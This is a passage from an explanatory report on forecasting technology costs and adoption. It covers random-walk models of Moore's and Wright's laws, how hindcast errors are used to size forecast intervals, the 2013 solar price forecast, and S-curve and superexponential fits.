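Each run uses the model to generate a replica of the dataset, so the model is true of the replica. The replicas have the same mix of short and long series as the real data, including a 79-year one, and their forecasts overlap in the same way. If the real average error lies outside the range that contains 95% of the replicas' averages, the model probably doesn't describe the real data. Farmer and Lafond ran 10,000 replicas to check the shape of the error distribution. They rejected a model with independent shocks and accepted one in which shocks partly carry over to the next year.

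The replicas also deal with two smaller difficulties. The formula for the expected error is only approximate when shocks carry over and the window is as short as five changes, and the errors in a finite collection would differ from it by chance even if it were exact. Lafond and colleagues, who use the same remedy, add that overlap is a somewhat limited problem in a collection of many short series, since most of the errors then come from different technologies. This is a fair point for short forecast horizons, but it is much weaker at 15 or 20 years, where a few long series supply most of the errors.

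However, Farmer and Lafond simulate each technology separately, so the replicas leave out shocks that hit several technologies in the same year, such as a jump in oil prices that raises the cost of many of the chemicals. If such shocks were common, the real data contain fewer independent surprises than the replicas do, and chance could produce a wider range of results than the simulations indicate. That would make it harder to reject any model, including the one with independent shocks. Simulating shocks that are correlated within each industry would show how much this matters.

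## Turning the misses into a formula for interval width

The errors from a two-year forecast for milk and a 15-year forecast for memory chips can't go into the same distribution without first working out how large an error to expect from each. Farmer and Lafond calculate this with a simple model of how costs change from year to year. The model gives an expected error for any volatility, forecast horizon and estimation window, so a forecaster can also use it to set the width of a new interval.

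### A line with scatter or a random walk

The usual way to fit Moore's law treats the data as a straight line with independent scatter:

log cost(t) = log cost(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is the distance from the line in year t. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift:

log cost(t) = log cost(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year adds the drift μ and a random shock n(t). The shocks are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility.

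Suppose a product's log cost normally falls by 0.10 a year, but this year it is 0.20 above the trend. If the excess is scatter around the trend, a forecaster should expect log cost to return to the trend next year, a fall of 0.30. If log cost follows a random walk, the excess is permanent, and the forecaster should expect the usual fall of 0.10 from the higher level.

If the forecaster knew the true parameters, only the errors of the random walk would grow with the forecast horizon. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that the contrast is less sharp when the parameters have to be estimated, because the error variance then grows with the square of the horizon in both models. The amount of growth still differs greatly. With 20 yearly data points, the standard error of a 20-year forecast is about 1.4 times that of a one-year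 forecast under the textbook regression formula, and about six times under the random walk.

A series of 20 points is too short for a statistical test to tell the two models apart reliably. Farmer and Lafond rely mainly on the random walk's better forecasts. Lafond and colleagues looked for other evidence when they built the same kind of model for Wright's law. The version with independent scatter generally left more variation unexplained, and about half of the series showed a warning sign of a spurious fit, which can occur when two unrelated series both have a trend. They say they did not test this rigorously, so the evidence for the random walk is good but not conclusive.

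### Accumulated shocks and a misestimated drift

The log error of a random-walk forecast is τ × (μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the shocks in the τ years ahead. Its variance takes four steps:

1. Each future shock has variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K²τ.
2. The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of m past yearly changes, each with variance K². The average has variance K²/m.
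3. The forecast multiplies the mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This gives K²τ²/m.
4. The mistake in the drift comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances add up.

The result is

variance of the log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks | From the drift, m = 5 | From the drift, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
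| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12.1 |

The entries are in units of K². The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon in years equals the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. At 20 years, error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of the variance with the five-change window of the hindcasts, and less than 40% with the 33 changes available for solar modules. More past data reduces only this error, so even an unlimited record would leave a standard deviation of about 4.5K at 20 years.

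On a logarithmic scale, the interval widens fastest in the first years. When τ is small compared with m, the standard deviation grows with the square root of τ. When τ is large, it grows by about K/√m per year, because most of the forecast error then comes from misestimating the slope.

### Why the errors follow a Student t distribution

If the forecaster knew K, the log error divided by K√(τ + τ²/m) would follow a standard normal distribution for every technology. But the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m yearly changes. Sometimes those changes happen to be close together, which makes the estimate K̂ too small and the error divided by it very large.

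For independent normal shocks the effect is known exactly. The quantity (m − 1) × K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is missing because the forecaster has already used the data to estimate the drift. A normal variable divided by the square root of such an estimate follows the Student t distribution, which is like the normal distribution but with more weight far from the centre. So

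log error ÷ (K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m)) follows a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

A 95% interval reaches 2.78 estimated standard deviations on each side with m = 5 and 2.04 with m = 33, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The average squared error also grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and infinite for m = 3, so the hindcasts need a window of at least four changes.

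None of the technology's own parameters appears on the right-hand side, so errors for any product at any forecast horizon should come from one distribution and can be pooled. The three forecasts for the invented product with eight years of data are as follows.

| Forecast | Log error | K̂ | √(τ + τ²/m) | Rescaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 for year 7 | +0.15 | 0.038 | 1.10 | 3.6 |
| Year 6 for year 8 | +0.20 | 0.038 | 1.67 | 3.1 |
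| Year 7 for year 8 | +0.02 | 0.077 | 1.10 | 0.2 |

The largest log error is not the largest rescaled error, because errors tend to be larger in a two-year forecast than in a shorter one. A rescaled error of 3.6 or more in either direction would happen about once in 3,000 forecasts under a normal distribution, but about once in 40 under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, so an error this large isn't alarming in a collection of thousands.

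### When one year's shock carries over into the next

Farmer and Lafond found that the formula with independent shocks predicts mean squared errors that are too small by about a factor of two, though their predicted growth with the forecast horizon looks about right. If the true variance is twice what the forecaster assumes, an interval meant to contain 95% of outcomes will contain only about 83% of them.

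They therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

log cost(t) − log cost(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

Here v is each year's new shock, with standard deviation σ, and θ is the autocorrelation parameter. If θ is 0.63, a shock that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year, for a lasting total of 0.163. Because each yearly change now includes that year's shock plus θ times the previous year's, its variance is K² = (1 + θ²)σ².

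One reason to expect positive values of θ is that many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging creates correlation between successive changes even when changes in the underlying price are uncorrelated. In a simple example from San José State University, a price takes independent random steps and an analyst averages each pair of neighbouring periods. Each change in the average is half of one step plus half of the next, so successive changes share a step. Holbrook Working worked out the general case in 1960. For yearly averages of a price that moves at random every day, the correlation between successive changes is about 0.25, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.27.

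Farmer and Lafond keep the simple forecast, which adds the estimated drift to the latest cost, and recalculate its error. The variance becomes σ²A*, where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

The last bracket is the one from the basic formula. The bracket before it would be (1 + θ)² = 1 + 2θ + θ² if every shock had its full effect, since a shock of size v eventually moves the cost by (1 + θ)v. The factor (m − 1)/m slightly reduces the middle term because of what happens at the ends of the estimation window. For example, a shock in the last observed year pushes up the estimated drift, and its delayed effect pushes up the next year's cost, so the two effects partly cancel in the forecast error. The −2θ at the front arises because the shock in the target year hasn't yet had its delayed effect.

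With θ = 0, A* is just τ + τ²/m. For long forecast horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues give a simpler version:

variance of the log error ≈ K² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond found that this approximation gives almost the same interval as the full calculation for solar modules. The extra factor is 1 for θ = 0, about 1.5 for θ = 0.25 and about 1.9 for θ = 0.63, and its maximum is 2, at θ = 1. Matching the hindcast errors took a factor close to that maximum, and they say the errors might well have been too large for any θ below 1 to produce.

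Rescaled errors from the extended model still approximately follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Successive changes are now positively correlated, so a short window underestimates the variance K on average, by about 18% with five changes and θ = 0.63. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, the approximation is very good with more than 30 changes and reasonable with more than 15.

### What the hindcasts can tell about θ

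A separate θ for each technology would be more realistic, but a 15-year record is too short to estimate one. Farmer and Lafond use a single θ for all technologies and estimate it in two ways, which give different results.

One way to get a single value is to average the values fitted to the individual series. Eight series were dropped because their estimates were close to 1 or −1, which probably means that the fit had gone wrong. The other 45 average 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and 35 are positive. Weighting each technology by its number of forecasts gives an average of 0.25.

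The alternative is to choose θ so that simulated errors match the real ones. This meant simulating 3,000 copies of the dataset for each candidate value and comparing the real and simulated mean squared errors at each forecast horizon from one to 20 years. The best match was θ = 0.63.

| θ | Source | Test against the 6,391 real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent shocks | Squared errors about half as large as the real ones; very strongly rejected |
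| 0.25 | Average of individual series | Errors somewhat too small up to six years ahead; distribution rejected (p between 0.1% and 1.1%) |
| 0.63 | Matched to the errors | Distribution accepted (p between 16% and 21%) |

The p-values are the share of simulated datasets that lie further from the t distribution than the real data do. Farmer and Lafond measured that distance in three ways, which explains the ranges. The evidence against 0.25 is weaker than a p-value of 0.1% suggests, because the simulations leave out shocks that affect several technologies at once.

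Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the average size of the errors, so that match is weak evidence for the model. Better evidence is that this one value fits 20 forecast horizons at once, and that the pooled errors then have roughly the predicted shape. The fit is worst at one and two years ahead, where the real errors are visibly larger than predicted but still within or at the edge of the 95% range for simulated data.

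The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that θ captures more than how one year's shock carries over. Yearly averaging alone would give a pure random walk a θ of about 0.27, close to the lower figure. The rest of the extra error must come from other sources, such as trends that change speed or sector-wide shocks, and a larger θ absorbs it. Lafond and colleagues say they add this kind of noise partly to make the theoretical errors as large as the observed ones.

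Another of Farmer and Lafond's checks suggests this. They made forecasts with the extended model and looked for the θ that gave the smallest errors. It was 0.26 for forecasts one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. If the model were exactly right, the same θ would be best at every horizon. One would expect the best θ to rise with the horizon if some deviations last for several years. The extended model improved accuracy by only a few percent, even one year ahead, so they kept the simple forecast.

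Lafond and colleagues later stopped using matching. For Wright's law, it gave a value of about 0.4, but the result changed with the estimation window and the longest forecast horizon included, which they take as a sign that the model is partly wrong. They used the averages instead, 0.19 for Wright's law and 0.23 for Moore's law.

The disagreement over θ has a modest effect on the width of an interval. At long range, θ = 0.63 gives an interval about 14% wider than θ = 0.25 and about 38% wider than θ = 0. The safer choice is 0.63, because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made. With 0.25, a few too many outcomes will probably fall outside the interval.

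### Setting an interval for a new forecast

A forecaster needs the volatility K̂, the number of past yearly changes m, and the forecast horizon τ. The table gives the standard deviation of the log error, calculated from the full formula, as a multiple of K̂.

| Years ahead | m = 15, θ = 0 | m = 15, θ = 0.63 | m = 33, θ = 0 | m = 33, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
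| 10 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |

For a technology with 15 past changes and a volatility of 0.10, a ten-year forecast with θ = 0.63 has a standard deviation of 0.55 in log cost. The t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom puts 95% of outcomes within 2.14 standard deviations, so the interval extends 1.17 in log cost on each side of the forecast, or a factor of 3.2 in cost either way. With θ = 0, the factor would be 2.4.

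The choice of θ makes no difference one year ahead, yet the real errors exceeded the predicted errors most in the shortest forecasts. It would therefore be sensible to make the interval for a forecast one or two years ahead a little wider than the formula gives.

### Fat tails, long memory and broken trends

Farmer and Lafond also considered whether the errors were oversized because the shocks have fat tails, meaning that extreme years are more common than under a normal distribution. They simulated random walks with shocks from t distributions with three and seven degrees of freedom. These shocks enlarged the errors mostly at short horizons, whereas the real errors are too large at every horizon. Fat tails may well exist and could help explain the misses at one and two years, but they can't be the main cause.

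They also expected to find long memory, in which a shock affects the changes in all later years and its influence fades very slowly. Errors would then grow faster with the forecast horizon than in a random walk. The actual errors grow roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, so they did not pursue the idea. This test is probably not very sensitive, though. With only five changes in the window, the error from misestimating the drift makes up most of the total and already grows with the square of the horizon, so it could hide a moderate amount of long memory.

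Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks, where a technology's trend changed, but their hindcasts spanned those breaks, so the pooled errors include their effects. An interval based on θ = 0.63 therefore allows for breaks at about the rate they occurred in the 53 technologies that passed the filter. It does not allow extra width for a technology whose trend is more likely than most to change.

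Farmer and Lafond tried estimation windows of up to 16 changes and found that forecast errors fell as the window grew, roughly as the model with constant drift predicts. If trends broke often, short windows would have forecast better than long ones, because the older data would be misleading. They conclude that a forecaster should use all the available data. They extended the test to 35 changes with similar results, although only five technologies have records that long.

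This is weaker evidence for stable trends than it looks, because each error was divided by the volatility estimated from the same window, and a longer window improves that estimate too. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula with θ = 0 implies that the rescaled squared error should fall by a factor of 5.6 when the window grows from four changes to 16. Better drift estimates account for a factor of 2.2. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from better volatility estimates, and it would probably appear even if old data did little to improve the forecast. The mix of technologies also differs between the two windows, because some with enough data for a window of four don't have enough for a window of 16.

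Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to end up above the forecast, so progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. They warn that few technologies have records long enough to show this. But the filter had already removed products whose costs had stopped falling overall, so the bias could easily be larger in a collection that kept them.

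The formula does not account for this lean, because its intervals are symmetric around the extended trend. A forecaster looking 15 or 20 years ahead has some reason to put more of the interval on the side of slower progress, but there are too few hindcasts at that range to determine how much more.

### Faster technologies are less predictable

The volatility K sets the scale of every interval, so a short or missing record is a serious problem. Farmer and Lafond found a pattern that can help. Across their 53 technologies, the ones that improve faster are also more volatile, and a straight-line fit gives

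K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

The drift μ is negative for a falling cost, so a cost that falls by 0.10 a year has an expected volatility of about 0.10. The fit accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87), but some technologies are far from the line.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Volatility from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
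| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DRAM chips | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The fit can be inaccurate for the fastest-improving technologies, such as transistors and DNA sequencing. A typical yearly surprise is a factor of 1.3 for transistors, compared with 1.5 from the fit, and 2.3 for DNA sequencing, compared with 1.9 from the fit. On a logarithmic scale, an interval set from the fit would be about two thirds too wide for transistors and about a fifth too narrow for DNA sequencing.

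The high R² also depends on very few cases. Only five of the 53 technologies, the last five in the table, improve faster than 0.12 a year. The other 48 are bunched together at the slow end, so the five largely determine the slope. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve in which volatility rises less than proportionally with the rate of improvement. It has a lower R² of 0.73. It gives a volatility of about 0.31 for transistors, which is closer, and 0.45 for DNA sequencing, which is much too low.

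Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected the pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Short records may also explain part of the pattern, because one very large fall in cost in a series of 12 yearly changes raises both the average rate of improvement and the spread around it. This could apply to DNA sequencing, which has the highest value of both and only 13 years of data.

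The relation is useful as a first guess when a technology's record is too short to estimate K, as with the task time horizon of AI systems. If the record has 20 or more changes, the technology's own volatility is a better guide. For solar modules, that volatility is about 1.5 times what the fit implies.

### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond used their formula to forecast the price of solar modules up to 2030. The 33 yearly changes in their data had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and the forecast started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. They say the volatility is fairly large because the price strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s.

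For 2030 the forecast horizon is 17 years. The central forecast is that log cost falls by 1.70, which brings the cost to about $0.15. The basic variance factor τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. With θ = 0.63, A* is 66.2, and dividing by 1 + θ² gives 47.4. The standard deviation of the log error is 0.15 × √47.4, or 1.03.

The price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013 only if the log error is at least +1.70. That is 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast, and a normal distribution gives it a probability of about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond report. The same calculation with the other values of θ gives the rest of the table.

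| θ | Standard deviation of the log error | 95% interval for the 2030 price | Chance of no fall by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | $0.034 to $0.67 | About 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | $0.025 to $0.90 | About 3% |
| 0.63 | 1.03 | $0.020 to $1.13 | About 5% |

The central forecast is the same in every row, but the chance of no fall in price changes by a factor of four with θ. That chance is even more sensitive to the volatility, K. If Farmer and Lafond had taken K from the relation with drift, they would have used about 0.10 instead of 0.15, and the chance of no fall would have been under 1% even with θ = 0.63. Solar prices since 2013 can't show which of these probabilities was right, because a single technology gives only one outcome.

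The forecast's drift and volatility come entirely from solar modules, and only θ comes from the pooled errors. The 53 technologies also give a reason to trust the form of the distribution, because it described errors across many products. Farmer and Lafond add that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity look narrow next to the paper's own ranges, although the paper's cover only the modules.

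They also compare solar modules with an imaginary competitor that costs a third as much in 2013 and whose cost, like coal's, has no trend. At a drift of −0.10, solar modules should catch up after about 11 years, in 2024. The volatility of the two technologies doesn't change this date, but it does affect how confident a forecaster can be in it. If the two costs move independently, the variances of their log errors add. The formula gives solar modules about a 72% chance of being cheaper in 2030 if the competitor's cost never changes, and about 66% if it is as volatile as solar's.

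Researchers still use forecasts of this general kind. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of work at INET Oxford on time series models for performance curves. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) uses Moore's law to forecast the components of the cost of renewable electricity, and leaves Wright's law out of its main results, citing simplicity.

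## Choosing what the trend depends on: time, production or an S-curve

The error formula behind the solar forecast applies only to the rule that adds a constant drift to the latest cost. Other rules have different errors, so a forecaster has to choose a rule before setting the width of the interval. Cost may depend on how much of a product firms have made rather than on time. Growth may level off, as telephone adoption does once nearly every household has one, or speed up, as it seems to have done in computing for over a century.

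### Wright's law in yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law on 51 technologies, almost the same set that Farmer and Lafond used. They left out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Instead of fitting a line to log cost and log cumulative production, as Alberth did, they related the yearly changes:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + shock

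The shocks accumulate, as they do in the random walk with drift. The forecast takes the latest log cost and adds ω times the growth in log cumulative production over the years ahead. If the shocks are independent, its error has this variance:

variance of the log error = σ² × (τ + S²/P)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, S is the total growth in log cumulative production over the τ years ahead, and P is the sum of the squares of the m past yearly growth figures. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the S²/P term comes from the error in ω. If log cumulative production grows by r every year, S is τr and P is mr². Then r cancels, S²/P becomes τ²/m, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. The two formulas still agree when one year's shock carries over into the next.

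They differ when production grows unevenly. Uneven growth in the past makes P larger and the interval narrower, because a mix of fast and slow years makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production. Faster growth in the future makes the interval wider, so a forecast that assumes an ambitious deployment plan needs a wider interval than one that assumes business as usual. With 20 past changes, steady growth and a forecast ten years ahead, τ + S²/P is 10 + 5 = 15. If a government programme then doubles the growth rate of cumulative production, the sum becomes 10 + 20 = 30, and the interval is 41% wider.

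Wright's law also needs a production history back to the first unit, which few records contain. Lafond and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that production had always grown at its average rate in the record. This can give strange results for products whose output grows slowly. Cumulative production of neoprene rubber grew by about 1.5% a year, and the estimated ω of −1.45 means that each doubling cuts the cost by 63%. At that growth rate a doubling takes about 46 years, but the record covers only 13, so the estimate is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if production suddenly rose sharply.

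### How the errors of the two rules compare

When Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law and Wright's law on past data, the two forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law did only slightly better, and its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts. Nagy and colleagues had found much the same with a different fitting method.

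Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation showing that if production grows by about 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as that of production itself. For beer, the volatility was 0.09 for production and less than 0.02 for cumulative production. The logarithm of cumulative production is then almost a straight line over time, so a forecasting rule based on it can't differ much from one based on time.

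There are exceptions in both directions. For titanium sponge, whose production was very volatile, Wright's law left yearly shocks of 0.075 unexplained, compared with 0.099 for Moore's law. For hard disk drives, Wright's law did worse, leaving 0.36 compared with 0.31.

The slight overall advantage of Wright's law is probably overstated. Lafond and colleagues gave each replayed forecast the actual production figures for the years it was predicting, so that they could test the rule separately from any forecast of production. A real forecaster has to predict production too, and will get it partly wrong.

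For solar modules, uncertainty about future production cancels the advantage of Wright's law over Moore's law. Wright's law leaves a yearly volatility of 0.145 in log cost, compared with 0.153 for Moore's law. The growth of cumulative production had a volatility of 0.133, which translates to about 0.05 in log cost when ω is −0.38. Adding the variances gives a combined volatility of 0.154, about the same as for Moore's law. This calculation treats production surprises as independent from year to year. In practice a boom or slump tends to last, so over ten or 20 years uncertainty about production would probably add more to the forecast errors of Wright's law than this.

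Moore's law is therefore the better default for forecasting a cost on a given date. It needs only one data series, and Lafond and colleagues call it simpler and almost as accurate when production keeps growing as before. A government cannot use it to estimate what a subsidy would achieve, because its forecast does not depend on how much is produced. Wright's law can provide that estimate if production drives cost down. The correlation between production and cost is well established, but Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link is not. Some of the causation must run the other way, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. A planner who attributes the whole correlation to learning would overestimate the subsidy's effect.

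### Why an early S-curve looks like an exponential

A production forecast can't assume exponential growth forever, because markets fill up. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, found that S-curves were the most widely used growth curves in the studies it covered. The simplest is the logistic curve:

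Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Y is the level of adoption, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate of adoption is k × (1 − Y/L). When Y is far below L, the growth rate is close to k, so the curve is almost exponential. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) makes the same point about models of population growth.

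The table compares a logistic curve with an exponential. Both start at 1% of the logistic curve's ceiling and initially grow by about 0.30 a year in log terms.

| Year | Exponential, % of ceiling | Logistic, % of ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 90 | 48 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 403 | 80 | 5.0 |

After ten years the curves are about 0.17 apart in log terms. If adoption receives a random shock of 0.10 each year and the shocks accumulate, they would typically move log adoption by about 0.32 over that time. The forecaster doesn't know the true growth rate either, and an exponential with slightly slower growth would remove most of the gap. The difference is easier to see by year 15, but by then adoption is already near half the ceiling.

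The ceiling of a fitted S-curve is usually too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to work out how uncertain the ceiling is when only part of the curve has been completed. It recommends favouring the answer with the highest ceiling, which is a sensible correction for the bias but doesn't provide an interval.

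In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) found the same bias in simulations. The estimated ceiling can still be too low when the data cover 30% of the curve, and the estimates vary a lot. The growth rate and the noise are easier to estimate, so Wagenvoort uses them to simulate many histories, measures how far the fit underestimates the ceiling in these, and adjusts the estimate from the real data accordingly.

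This correction assumes that the curve has the right shape, which early data may not confirm. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) gives the example of a new product whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, sales to enthusiasts don't show when growth will slow or where it will stop. A curve with only three parameters gives a precise fit, but the paper calls this precision "spurious certainty". S-curves fitted to AI results have the same problem.

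### Forecasting adoption for 120 technologies

The best way to handle uncertainty about a ceiling is to study technologies that have already reached theirs. Wagenvoort and colleagues did this for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. From 1,362 series, they kept those that had reached at least about 80% of their estimated ceiling. They also cut off any later decline, since the model covers only growth and levelling off.

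They chose the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, a generalisation of the logistic in which the growth rate is

k × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

With β = 1 this is the logistic curve. They use β = 2/3 for every technology, so growth slows earlier. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to 86% of its initial value, compared with 95% for the logistic. After they rescaled each technology by its own ceiling, growth rate and timing, the single curve explained 93% of the variation. They chose those three parameters for each technology after its growth was nearly complete, so the fit is not evidence of forecasting accuracy.

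Wagenvoort and colleagues backtested their forecasts at several stages of each technology's growth, using only the data up to that point to estimate its ceiling, growth rate and noise. They started from a prior distribution, meaning a spread of plausible values, informed by the whole collection of technologies. A few inputs, such as β = 2/3, came from the full histories, so the test was not completely out-of-sample. They report that point forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when the technology is at 5% of its ceiling and the forecasts extend decades ahead.

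The thesis version of the study gives larger errors. The table shows the median error of forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, for 68 technologies with enough early data, converted from log errors into factors. The Gompertz curve is another common S-curve, in which growth slows from the start.

| Level the technology had actually reached | Bertalanffy–Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
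| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Except for the nearest target, the median miss across technologies is a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The thesis calls these errors "typically less than 100%", probably because a natural log error of 1 looks like 100%, though it is a factor of 2.7. The figures may have changed in the later working paper, but a forecaster should plan on a typical miss closer to a factor of three than two at this early stage. Forecasts made later, at 25% or 50% of the ceiling, were more accurate for most targets.

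Wagenvoort also checked whether 10% of outcomes fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts, 50% below the 50th, and so on, as they should if the intervals are right. The largest gap between the stated and actual shares was 30 percentage points for forecasts made at 5% of the ceiling, and 17 to 22 points for forecasts made later. Too many outcomes fell above the top of the range, so adoption tended to grow faster than the model predicted.

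Wagenvoort then stretched the forecast distributions, mostly upwards, by an amount fitted to the backtests. This reduced the largest gap to between 10 and 14 points, and refitting the stretch with each technology left out in turn gave almost the same result. The widened intervals are therefore still only roughly calibrated, although the largest gap anywhere in the distribution does not directly give the coverage of a 90% interval. Forecasts of artificial data generated by the model itself needed almost no stretching, so the extra width makes up for a real mismatch between the model and the technologies.

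A forecaster can't tell exactly how far along its S-curve a new technology is. The thesis puts solar power at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, because solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential. Forecasts for 2050 are therefore very wide. Wagenvoort and colleagues give a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290. The thesis, also from 2026, gives a median of about 80, with an interval of 13 to 470. The median barely changed between the two versions, but the top of the range fell by more than a third, so the upper end of such an interval depends heavily on modelling choices.

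The best-fitting curve has also changed during the project. When Farmer presented results from 47 technologies at the Santa Fe Institute, he used the Gompertz curve. In the later tests on 120 technologies, Gompertz forecasts were strongly biased towards underestimating growth, and their intervals were much too narrow. A forecaster who had adopted the Gompertz curve could not have foreseen this from how well it fitted.

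Other researchers doubt that any one curve is universal. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, treats S-curves as empirical regularities rather than laws, and warns that careless use can make a politically contested process look inevitable. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, replayed forecasts for energy technologies and found that metrics designed for separate phases of growth did better than fitted S-curve parameters. Their results concern technologies whose growth depends on policy, so they don't refute the 120-technology study, but planners working on renewable energy should take them seriously. As Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge, the 120-technology collection also consists mostly of successes, and a new technology may not succeed.

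All of these errors concern adoption, not cost or capability. Adoption has an obvious ceiling, such as the number of households that might buy a phone. Prices and measures of what a machine can do have no such limit, so a factor of 2.7 is not a suitable typical error for either. The adoption errors can still enter a cost forecast through Wright's law. If cumulative solar production ends up 2.7 times lower than forecast, modules will cost about 46% more than forecast with an ω of −0.38, even if Wright's law holds exactly.

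### Trends that speed up

Growth can also depart from an exponential in the other direction. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of progress from the records that Koh and Magee had compiled. The measures cover data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost, and five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They used only the data points that set a new record, and fitted this curve:

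performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, where the formula gives infinite performance. The estimate of λ was significantly below zero for all six measures, which is evidence against a constant doubling time.

Infinite performance is impossible, so this curve must fail at some point, and the estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two joined exponentials with a break between them, and a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The joined exponentials scored best for five of the six measures on a test that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. All of the curves follow the past data closely but diverge widely when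 extended. Nagy and colleagues tested only how well the curves fit the past, and they call such fits an unreliable guide to the future.

Acceleration matters for an interval because a rule with constant drift will miss in the same direction every time. Suppose the yearly growth in log performance rises by 0.005 each year, which would take it from 0 to 0.50 in a century. A forecaster who averages the last 20 changes and looks ten years ahead will be too low by 0.75 in log terms, a factor of about 2.1. Averaging only the last five changes reduces the miss to 0.375, a factor of about 1.5. Farmer and Lafond's advice to use all available data is therefore risky for a series that has clearly been speeding up.

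Their own long-range forecasts, by contrast, tended to overestimate progress. The evidence from cost curves therefore conflicts with the evidence from computing. Without a specific reason to expect faster or slower progress, it makes sense to keep the central forecast on a constant drift and allow for errors in both directions. An accelerating curve is still useful as a second scenario, but it should not set the width of an interval, because nobody has measured its forecast errors on a broad collection of technologies.

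### Which rule suits which forecast

| Rule | Data needed | Evidence on its errors | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law as a random walk with drift | Yearly cost or performance | Farmer and Lafond: 53 technologies with falling costs, up to 20 years ahead | Cost or performance on a given date, when production is likely to keep growing as before |
| Wright's law in yearly changes | Yearly cost and production, plus a plan or forecast for future production | Lafond and colleagues: 51 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, with future production known | Comparing policies or investments that would change production |
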